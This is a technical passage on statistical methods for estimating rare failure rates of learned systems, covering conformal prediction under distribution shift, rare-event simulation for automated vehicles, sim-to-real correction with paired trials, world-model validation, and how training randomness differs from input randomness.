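In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied conformal prediction under the severe shift caused by COVID-19. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, set thresholds for 90% coverage using data from February to July, and tested them on later data. On held-out data from the months used for the thresholds, coverage was between 84% and 99.9%. On the later data, it stayed at 99.9% for one task but fell to 22%, 14% and 12% for three others.

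Standard tests for distribution shift detected a change in all eight tasks, but the size of the shift they measured had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage. How heavily a model relied on a single feature was a better predictor. In two of the three worst cases, that feature was a sales document number, and only 2% of the numbers in the training and later data appeared in both. This predictor worked for gradient-boosted trees but much less well for neural networks.

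Lee also tried a method that adjusts the threshold as errors appear. It recovered much of the lost coverage, but for one task the sets contained 74% to 89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to be useful. Two other methods have reduced the loss without new labels. *KMM-CP* (2026), which reweights examples without estimating densities, cut the coverage gap in predicting molecular properties by more than half compared with existing methods. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own labels for the new data. This recovered some of the lost coverage in image classification but also made the sets larger.

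Real shifts can also do much less damage than a worst-case bound allows. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics problems, with a target coverage of 88%, and tested it on increasingly different material, up to the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The guaranteed coverage fell as the total variation distance grew, but the actual coverage stayed well above the guarantee.

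### Loose bounds or doubtful assumptions

Researchers disagree about which weakness is worse. Cauchois and colleagues defend broad protection because, in practice, a change in the mix of inputs alone is no more plausible than other shifts, especially when unrecorded factors affect the outcome. Critics answer that worst-case methods guard against an adversary that doesn't exist. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) observes that existing guarantees for distributionally robust training cover either no shift or an adversarial one, and derives bounds for the deployment environment.

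Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, offer evidence for both complaints. They analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they used the full results from one and the participants' characteristics, such as age and education, from the other to predict an interval for the second site's result. The intervals were meant to contain that result 95% of the time, but those that ignored differences between the sites did so less often. Intervals adjusted for the participants' characteristics also fell short, sometimes by more, because the adjustment left out the uncertainty from unrecorded differences. Worst-case intervals based on KL divergence reached 95% but were far too wide.

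Jin and colleagues compromise by assuming that the unseen change, measured in standard deviations, is no larger than the visible change in participants' characteristics. The resulting intervals were much shorter and had about 95% coverage in most cases. They limit this conclusion to shifts made up of many small accidental differences. It might not hold, for example, if one site recruited students and the other only middle-aged people.

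Even this compromise is too loose for very rare failures. When p is 10⁻⁶, the standard deviation of the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success) is about 10⁻³. If the visible features of trips shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the rule allows the failure rate to rise by 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the limit. A general measure of distance is therefore not enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁶. The claim needs stronger assumptions, such as a causal reason to expect the same failure rate in heavy rain in both cities.

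### Choosing a method

| Method | Covers a new mix of inputs | Covers a new correct response | What it needs from deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, including weighted conformal prediction | Yes, if the tests include every kind | No | Unlabelled inputs |
| Bishop and Povyakalo's bound | Yes, between classes | No | An upper limit on each class's share |
| Worst case within a chosen distance | Yes, within the distance | Yes, within the distance | A justified distance |
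| New random tests in deployment | Yes | Yes | Labelled results, about 3.0 million without a failure for 10⁻⁶ |

An engineer can choose between them in this order:

1. If the correct response may have changed for some inputs, discard the old results for those inputs and test them again.
2. Estimate the share of deployment that is of an untested kind. Multiply it by the highest failure rate that the evidence can't exclude, which is 1 if there is no evidence. If the result exceeds the limit, test those inputs or keep them out of the service.
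3. If engineers can name the remaining classes and give a causal reason why each should fail equally often in both places, use Bishop and Povyakalo's bound with upper limits on the shares. Add tests to whichever class dominates it.
4. If they can't, try a worst-case bound. It may be adequate for a limit of 5%, but hardly ever for 10⁻⁶.
5. If that is too loose as well, claim only what new tests in deployment support.

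A small trial can expose a badly wrong assumption in the third step. If the delivery vehicle completes 300 trips in heavy rain in the new city without a failure, its failure rate in those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. Confirming that the rate is still below 10⁻⁴ would take 30,000 trips without a failure, as many trips as the original tests included.

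## Using failure rates measured in simulation

One delivery vehicle would need 125 days of continuous heavy rain to complete 30,000 trips in those conditions. A simulator could run as many trips overnight without endangering anyone. But the resulting failure rate describes the simulated world, and engineers need further evidence before applying it to a real street.

### More runs and the errors that remain

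A failure rate measured in simulation can be wrong because it comes from too few runs, because the simulator produces scenarios in the wrong proportions, or because the vehicle or its surroundings behave unrealistically within a scenario.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on one real trip in 10,000, and the delivery vehicle hits the child in 1% of these cases. If the vehicle has no other failures, its failure rate is 10⁻⁶ per trip. In the simulator, a child runs out on only one trip in 20,000. The simulated roads are also always dry, so the vehicle stops sooner and hits the child in only 0.2% of cases. The simulated failure rate is therefore 10⁻⁷ per trip.

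A million runs would probably contain no failures. A billion would contain about 100, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The extra runs make the estimate more precise, but it is still ten times too low. To correct it, engineers would need braking tests on real wet roads and records of how often children run into real streets.

### Making rare failures common

Even the sampling error is expensive to remove by ordinary simulation. Estimating a failure probability p with a relative standard error of ε takes about 1 ÷ (pε²) runs. If p is 10⁻⁶ and ε is 10%, that is 100 million runs. Rare-event simulation needs far fewer:

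1. Specify P(x), the probability of each scenario x in the simulator's model of the world.
2. Choose another distribution, Q, that makes dangerous scenarios common.
3. Draw n scenarios from Q and run each one.
4. Give each failure a weight of P(x) ÷ Q(x), to correct for how much more often Q produces that scenario.
5. Add up the weights and divide by n, counting the runs without failures as zero.

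This is the same importance sampling that Wu and Hilton used for language models, applied to traffic instead of prompts.

Suppose engineers have corrected the simulator, so that the child appears on one trip in 10,000 and the vehicle hits the child 1% of the time. They put the child in half of 20,000 runs and give each of those runs a weight of 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. About 100 runs end in a collision, so the estimated collision probability per trip is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20,000, or 10⁻⁶. The standard error is about 10% of that estimate. Ordinary simulation would need 5,000 times as many runs to be as precise.

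The method can badly underestimate the failure rate if Q rarely produces a situation that causes failures. Suppose the vehicle also fails whenever it meets a fallen scooter, which happens on one trip in a million, so the true rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the engineers don't know about scooters, only the runs without the child can include one, at the usual frequency. There is a 99% chance that none of the 20,000 runs includes a fallen scooter. The estimate then stays near 10⁻⁶, half the true rate, and its calculated standard error is still about 10%.

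### Two tests of automated cars

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) searches for Q by computer. The simulation had six cars on a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California. One was the car under test, and neural networks trained to imitate human drivers controlled the other five. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small threshold.

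Their search used the cross-entropy method. The computer runs a batch of scenarios, picks the few most dangerous (1% in the main experiment), and shifts Q towards scenarios like those. It then repeats the process with a new batch drawn from the shifted Q. After the last round, it draws fresh scenarios from the best version of Q and weights the results as above. In the final version of Q, the surrounding cars tended to box in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

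The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For one of the rarest events, 100,000 runs with the method gave an estimated probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵. The same number of ordinary runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, so the gain in precision for that event was modest.

Feng, Sun and colleagues achieved much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulations, the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Most moments in traffic carry no risk of a crash and would only add noise to the network's training, so they removed them. In one experiment this discarded 99.8% of the time steps.

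In 400-metre tests on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.2 × 10⁻³ of the hostile tests and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ of the ordinary ones. After weighting, the crash rate from the hostile tests matched the ordinary rate within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 hostile tests on average, against 190 million ordinary ones, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times.

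Another version, in which the network learned only from tests that it had directed itself, underestimated the crash rate. If such a network misses a manoeuvre that causes crashes, it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

### Whose traffic the rate describes

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as those from ordinary simulation in their own traffic model. They built this model from driving data collected in Michigan. It varies the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather.

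They also drove a real car among virtual cars on two test tracks, and simplified the traffic model for these experiments. Estimating the crash rate took about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. The car received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so it couldn't fail to detect them. The crash rates therefore describe its planning and control in simplified traffic. They would not include the missed obstacles that matter most for the delivery vehicle's detector.

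*TeraSim* (2025) reports a crash rate with a similar limitation. In about 6,000 simulated tests, Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, had an estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. The tests gave the planning software perfect information about the vehicle's surroundings. A rate this high could come from faults in the planner, the simulated traffic or the connection between them, and running more tests would not show which.

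O'Kelly and colleagues say that the probability of a dangerous event is meaningful only if the model of ordinary traffic can be estimated. They trained their simulated drivers on recordings from the same stretch of I-80, but they themselves chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds. Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has to extrapolate how people behave in the last seconds before a crash.

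### Checking a simulator for a particular claim

A simulator may be good enough for one claim and useless for another. To check it for a claim about collisions, engineers can take a random sample of real trips, reproduce each in the simulator with the same starting conditions, and compare the outcomes in pairs. They should compare the individual failures as well as the averages. Suppose 1,000 pairs in difficult conditions give these results:

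| | Simulated vehicle fails | Simulated vehicle succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle fails | 5 | 45 |
| Real vehicle succeeds | 45 | 905 |

The simulator reproduces only five of the 50 real failures, even though the real and simulated vehicles both fail on 5% of trips. Comparing only the average rates would show no error in the simulator. If the real failures happen mostly at dusk and the simulated ones mostly at noon, the real failure rate will rise in winter, when more trips happen at dusk, while the simulated rate falls.

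The pairs also give a bound on the gap:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of trips on which only the real vehicle fails.

Here that share is 4.5%. If n pairs contain no such trip, the 95% upper bound on the share is 3.0 ÷ n, as for any other failure. A thousand pairs with no such trip would therefore still allow a gap of 0.3%, which is 3,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁶. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁶ would take 3.0 million real trips, and with that many failure-free trips the engineers wouldn't need the simulator.

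Engineers can get a tighter bound by checking the simulator within each dangerous scenario. If a child runs out on at most one trip in 10,000, they can stage that scenario on a track with a dummy and pair each real run with a simulated one. If the real vehicle never fails when the simulated one succeeds in 3,000 pairs, the gap within the scenario is at most 10⁻³, which adds at most 10⁻⁷ to the overall rate. Each important scenario needs its own pairs, and engineers still need the earlier bound for untested situations.

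### Combining many simulations with a few real trials

Robotics researchers have recently used paired trials to correct simulated averages. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. In its simplest form,

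estimated real average = average of many simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. The researchers tested how well a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate would handle other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Getting an interval that narrow without simulation would have taken over 25% more real trials.

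The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7 for the tomato robot. For a second robot, which ran a general-purpose model called π₀, it was about 0.6, and the method needed about 20% fewer real trials. In an easier set of tests with π₀, the correlation was close to zero and simulation didn't help. Even when the correlation is high, extra simulations eventually stop helping, because the interval can't get narrower than a limit set by the differences within the pairs.

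The case where simulation gave no benefit is the most relevant to safety claims. The real robot's average score in that case was 0.983, so the simulator had little variation to predict. This form of the method helps only if the differences between real and simulated results vary less than the real results do. For a system that fails on one trip in a million, the simulated and real results must therefore differ on fewer than about one trip in a million.

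The guarantee also requires the paired and additional objects to come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took the additional ones from public libraries of 3D models. In one experiment with π₀, the average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the additional ones. If the libraries contain harder objects, the correction can't remove that difference, because it uses only the paired objects.

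*Sim2Val* (2025) reports larger savings for automated driving. It combined 138 pairs of real and simulated drives through intersections with 781 further simulations to estimate the average closest distance to other road users. Real drives alone would have needed 807 samples for the same precision. The correlation between real and simulated distances was 0.995, but closest distance is a continuous quantity that can be measured on every drive, while crashes are rare. Badithela and colleagues also warn that control variates, the statistical method used in *Sim2Val*, don't guarantee the stated confidence in small samples.

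*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) extends these methods by combining simulators with confidence intervals that remain valid however often the tester checks the results. A tester could stop as soon as the interval was narrow enough, without the inflated confidence that usually comes from deciding when to stop based on the results.

### Learned world models

A conventional simulator contains equations and objects that engineers wrote or measured. A learned world model is a neural network trained on recordings, usually video, to predict what happens after a given action. It can generate scenes that would take months to build by hand, but it is itself a learned system whose errors nobody can list in advance.

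Waymo (2026) introduced such a model in February. The Waymo World Model is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates camera images and lidar (laser-scanner) data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or other drivers' behaviour, and can create events that the fleet has never recorded, such as meeting a tornado or an elephant. Waymo did not compare simulated and real failure rates in the announcement. Engineers can simulate a tornado to see how the taxi reacts, but they need to know how often tornadoes occur before they can use the result to estimate a failure rate.

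*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a robot simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the robot's policy (the model that chooses its movements) and five tasks. The simulator is the video generator Veo 2, adapted to predict what four cameras would see as a two-armed robot moved. People scored each eight-second video as a success or failure.

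The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would harm performance most. Replacing the object to be handled did the most harm, followed by changing the background, while adding toys as distractions did the least. Some of the simulator's videos contained obvious errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere.

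Other world models also predict rankings well. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared real and predicted success rates for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions, and found a correlation of 0.983. In *ProWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two competing world models.

A high correlation doesn't make the absolute rates accurate. The line fitted to ProWorld's results is

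predicted success = 0.82 × real success + 10.5 percentage points.

A policy that always failed would appear to succeed 10.5% of the time, and one that never failed would appear to fail about 7.5% of the time. Errors of this size are harmless when choosing between a policy that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time. But if the failure limit is 10⁻⁶, the 7.5% error is about 75,000 times the limit.

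The direction of the error varies too. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it tested made tasks too easy. Some models in *DreamTrue* (2026) invented successes after the robot had failed to grasp an object. But one model in *PrimeSim* (2026) underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, which could lead a developer to reject the best version. (The last two studies compared world models with conventional simulators, so they don't measure agreement with reality.)

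The recordings of ordinary driving used to train driving models almost always end safely, even when they include a close call. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gave two existing models the moments before 100 real accidents, and the models often generated a future with no collision. Their average performance on ordinary roads would not have revealed this fault. A new model trained on a mixture of ordinary driving and accident videos, including about 6,200 clips of crashes, anticipated collisions better while keeping false ones relatively rare.

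Nor would realistic images. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two driving models and found that the one with better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions. They propose five levels of evidence:

1. The generated world looks coherent.
2. It responds differently to different actions.
3. Its developers state the conditions and length of run for which it is valid, and it refuses inputs outside them.
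4. They can tell whether the simulator or the tested policy caused a failure.
5. Simulated results correlate with real ones within the stated conditions.

This is a useful order of work, but even the highest level requires only a correlation. To support an absolute failure rate, developers would also have to bound the gap between simulated and real failures.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

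Even a careful check can miss a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the failure and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a simulation argument gives the delivery vehicle a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the failure probability is 10⁻³. The total is

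0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is eleven times the calculated figure. Improving the simulated result to 10⁻⁹ would still leave a total of 10⁻⁵.

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In a simulation, the theory might include the physics of braking, the model the traffic and the cameras, and the calculations the code. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99.2% chance given that theory, and the calculations have a 99.9% chance of being correct, the whole argument has about a 99% chance of being sound.

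Such figures are hard to justify, but the evidence suggests flaws are common. The researchers cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital studies suggest that about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These rates are only rough guides to how often simulations are flawed, since a retraction rate misses many errors and some errors don't affect the conclusion.

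When a calculated risk is tiny, a flaw in the calculation could mean that the true risk is much higher, but it can be only slightly lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Any realistic chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than that.

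Another objection is that the problem has no solution because every argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%. Two simulators that use the same traffic data or the same assumptions about braking would not be independent, so their agreement would be much less reassuring.

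### Where simulation helps most

Simulation is very good at finding faults, because a fault can be confirmed without knowing how often it occurs. In Google DeepMind's simulator, a robot told to grab a red block touched a person's hand, and in another test it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers then reproduced both behaviours with real props. Searching for worst cases can therefore be valuable even if the simulator's traffic model is inaccurate.

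Developers can also use simulation to compare two versions of a system, since an error that affects both equally doesn't change which one scores better. They still need some paired real trials to check that the simulator isn't biased against one version. The world model in *PrimeSim*, for example, was biased against the best policies.

An absolute rate needs measured frequencies for the dangerous scenarios, paired trials within them, and an allowance for untested situations and mistakes in the argument. For the delivery vehicle, engineers might divide a limit of 10⁻⁶ as follows:

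| Source of risk | Allowance per trip |
|---|---|
| Scenarios simulated and checked on a track | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Situations that nobody has tested | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The chance that the argument is wrong | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the last row requires a failure rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁵ when it is wrong. About 60,000 random real trips without a failure would support this with 95% confidence, and fifty vehicles could drive them in five days. Testing the full limit directly would take the same fleet 250 days. If the argument had a 10% chance of being wrong, the fleet would need 600,000 trips, which would take 50 days.

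## Separating training randomness from input randomness

The failure rates discussed so far mostly describe one finished system that receives random inputs. Many theorems about learned systems also average over randomness in how the system was developed, such as which training data the developers happened to collect. Someone who buys a single finished system needs to know which sources of randomness a stated probability covers.

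| Random element | A guarantee about it |
|---|---|
| Training data | Across repeated collections of street recordings, the resulting detectors fail on 1% of frames on average. |
| Training seed | Across repeated training runs on the same recordings, the resulting detectors fail on 1% of frames on average. |
| Calibration data | Across repeated draws of 1,000 calibration frames, the prediction sets contain the correct answer 90% of the time on average. |
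| Deployment inputs | This detector fails on 1% of the frames it meets. |
| The model's own sampling | This chatbot answers this question wrongly 1% of the time. |
| Noise added by a certification method | With random noise added to this image, the classifier answers "stop sign" 99% of the time. |

The training seed is a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples. Once the developer releases a model, its training data, seed and calibration data are fixed. The other three elements can differ each time someone uses the model.

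### Two processes with the same average

Suppose two companies train detectors. Every detector from company A fails on 1% of frames. At company B, 99 detectors in 100 never fail, and the other one fails on every frame. Both companies can truthfully report an average failure rate of 1%.

A buyer who runs one detector on a million frames should expect 10,000 failures on average from either company. With company A, the actual number will be close to that. With company B, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of a million. A fleet that runs copies of one company B detector has the same 1% chance of total failure as a single vehicle. A single test frame is enough to expose a bad detector from company B, but no amount of testing will find a better detector at company A.

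Training randomness can be harder to distinguish from input randomness when failures are rare. Suppose one training run in 1,000 produces a detector that fails on one frame in 1,000, and the other runs produce detectors that never fail. The average failure rate across runs is 10⁻⁶, but the bad detector's rate is 1,000 times higher. If a detector then handles 3,000 independent test frames without a failure, the chance that it is a bad one falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%.

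### Probably approximately correct guarantees

A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee keeps the two kinds of chance apart by giving each its own parameter:

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data, the trained model fails on at most a share ε of inputs.

The confidence parameter δ limits how often the data lead to a bad model, and the error parameter ε limits how often an acceptable model fails. If we count the seed as part of the draw, company A's process satisfies the guarantee with ε = 1% and δ = 0, and company B's satisfies it with ε = 0 and δ = 1%. The average failure rate can be as high as about ε + δ, so a guarantee with ε = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 5% allows an average failure rate of about 5%.

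A simple case shows where δ comes from. Suppose training picks one of H candidate models, and the chosen model makes no errors on n independent training examples. A candidate with a failure rate above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most e^(−nε). The chance that any of the bad candidates does so is at most H times that. Setting this product equal to δ gives

ε = [ln H + ln(1 ÷ δ)] ÷ n.

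The draw of the n examples is the only source of chance behind δ. The formula is weak for neural networks because it has to cover every model that training could have picked. A small network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. For the formula to show with 95% confidence that this network fails on at most 1% of inputs, the network would have to get 1.1 billion training examples right.

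If the developer finishes training before testing the model on fresh examples, H is 1 and about 300 examples are enough. This is the same bound as in random testing, and its confidence level refers to the random draw of test examples. Vovk (2012) remarks in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that several researchers have found such held-out estimates surprisingly hard to beat.

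H rises again if the developer uses the test to choose a model. Suppose the developer trains 20 detectors with different seeds, tests them all on the same examples, and releases one that makes no errors. H is then 20, and supporting a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes 6.0 million test examples instead of 3.0 million.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of candidates with distributions over models. According to *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), McAllester proved the first of them. The developer chooses a prior distribution π over models before seeing the data and another distribution, ρ, afterwards. In a common version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, every choice of ρ satisfies

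average failure rate under ρ ≤ average training error under ρ + √{[K + ln(2√n ÷ δ)] ÷ (2n)}.

K is the KL divergence between ρ and π, which here compares distributions of models instead of inputs. With 60,000 examples, a K of 1,000 nats and δ = 5%, the square root is 0.092, so the bound on the models' average failure rate is 9.2% even if they make no training errors.

The bound holds whether or not anyone believes the prior π, although a badly chosen π makes K large and the bound weak. The Bayesian claims about failure-free operation, by contrast, can be false if the prior is wrong.

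The left side averages over models as well as inputs, so it describes a system that draws a new model from ρ for every input. If the developer draws one model and releases it, the buyer faces company B's gamble again. Concentrating ρ on the released model doesn't help if π is spread smoothly over real-valued weights, because K is then infinite. The developer could instead release a majority vote of the models, weighted by ρ. The vote can be wrong only when models with at least half of ρ's probability are wrong, so its failure rate is at most twice the average, or 18.4% here.

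### Coverage with one calibration set

The usual 90% guarantee of conformal prediction is an average over both the new input and the calibration data, which the developer uses to set the threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that coverage changes if the developer repeats the calibration with new data. Even with unlimited test inputs, coverage would differ slightly from one calibration set to another.

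Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show how much it changes. If the examples are independent and no two scores are equal, coverage follows a beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance

α(1 − α) ÷ (n + 2),

where α is the target failure rate and n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and a 90% target, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 2% give coverage below 88%.

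A stricter threshold turns the average guarantee into a PAC guarantee. The ordinary method uses the 901st smallest of the 1,000 calibration scores as its threshold. Using the 916th instead gives 95% confidence that coverage with this calibration set is at least 90%. A simpler formula from Vovk's paper requires the 940th, which makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

For rare failures, the actual failure rate varies across calibration sets by about as much as the target rate. With 999,999 calibration examples, the average failure rate can be as low as 10⁻⁶, but its standard deviation is also about 10⁻⁶. There is a 37% chance that the actual rate is above 10⁻⁶ and a 5% chance that it is above 3 × 10⁻⁶. To be 95% confident that the actual rate is at most 10⁻⁶, the developer needs 3.0 million examples, as many as for direct testing. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026)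 points out that coverage may not follow the beta distribution under distribution shift.

These calculations assume that the calibration data are separate from the training data. Full conformal prediction uses every example for both, which avoids setting data aside but can resemble company B's process. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, prove that for some training algorithms, nearly 10% of large training sets give almost no coverage, even though average coverage is 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the example in their version of the proof highly degenerate, and practical algorithms may behave much better. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) shows that coverage can be guaranteed for one training set if the algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that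 removing one example hardly changes its predictions.

### Why coverage doesn't apply to a particular input

Even if coverage with the chosen calibration set is exactly 90%, a particular input may have a much higher chance of failure than 10%. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a 5% error rate that is wrong for 10% of men and no women. A developer can correct this by setting a separate threshold for each group, if each has enough calibration examples.

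A coverage guarantee can't usefully be extended to every individual input. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at each exact input, whatever the distribution of the data, and no input ever occurs twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method must include any given answer at least 90% of the time, however absurd the answer is. Such a method is no more informative than one that returns every possible answer 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The calibration data contain no example of the input, so without further assumptions the correct answer there could be anything.

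### Noise around a single image

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for a single input, but the main probability in that guarantee is over random noise added to the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) developed the method for normally distributed noise. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

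Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, which is above one half. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for any altered image within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 97.7% into 2.

The tester can only estimate p from noisy copies, so the certificate is itself probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "stop sign" for all of 1,000 noisy copies, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p, the probability of that answer when noise is added to this image, is at least 99.3%. The distance R is then about 1.2. The 99.9% confidence level allows for the chance that the tester happened to draw unrepresentative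 copies.

Neither figure is a failure rate over deployment inputs. Cohen and colleagues do report a result for a population of images. Their smoothed classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% on the ImageNet photograph collection, meaning that it labels 49% of the test images correctly and can certify those labels for changes smaller than 0.5.

A certified answer can still be wrong. If the original classifier mistakes a no-entry sign for a stop sign in nearly every noisy copy, the method certifies "stop sign". The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't apply if a buyer runs the original one alone to save computing time.

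### Equal test scores and different models

Testing the released model removes the uncertainty due to training randomness, but only for conditions like those of the test. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently from one another under other conditions.

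In one study, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the models' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on altered ones. Pairs of models disagreed on 16% of the ImageNet photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in more varied settings.

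Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease showed a similar effect. Performance varied more from model to model on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the difference.

Underspecification makes models from the same training process get worse by different amounts under shift, whereas a harder task alone should make them all get worse in the same way. The ordinary test can't predict which models will get worse the most. If the delivery company retrains its detector after a winter of good results at dusk, an unchanged score on daytime frames doesn't show that the new detector is as good at dusk as the old one.

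### Variation between training runs of language models

Language models' average scores are often stable across training runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and found that accuracy was generally consistent among models of the same size. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the success rates of 32-billion-parameter models trained to write code had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point or less across three seeds.

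Models from different training runs can have similar average scores but answer individual questions differently. The *PolyPythias* models agreed only moderately with others of the same size, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Two of the 50 runs were outliers in which error jumped suddenly during training. Such differences may be smaller in larger models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.

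Models trained with different seeds can differ much more under distribution shift, as image classifiers did. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds. On held-out recordings from the collection used for training, the word error rates of the best and worst models differed by 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by 8.57 points, and the model that did best on the first collection did worst on the second. With more varied training data, the seed still affected gaps between demographic groups, but less.

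Fine-tuning can also produce occasional bad runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The low-scoring model also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The paper reports this as a failure in roughly one run in three, but one bad run out of three is consistent with any true failure rate from about 1% to 91%.

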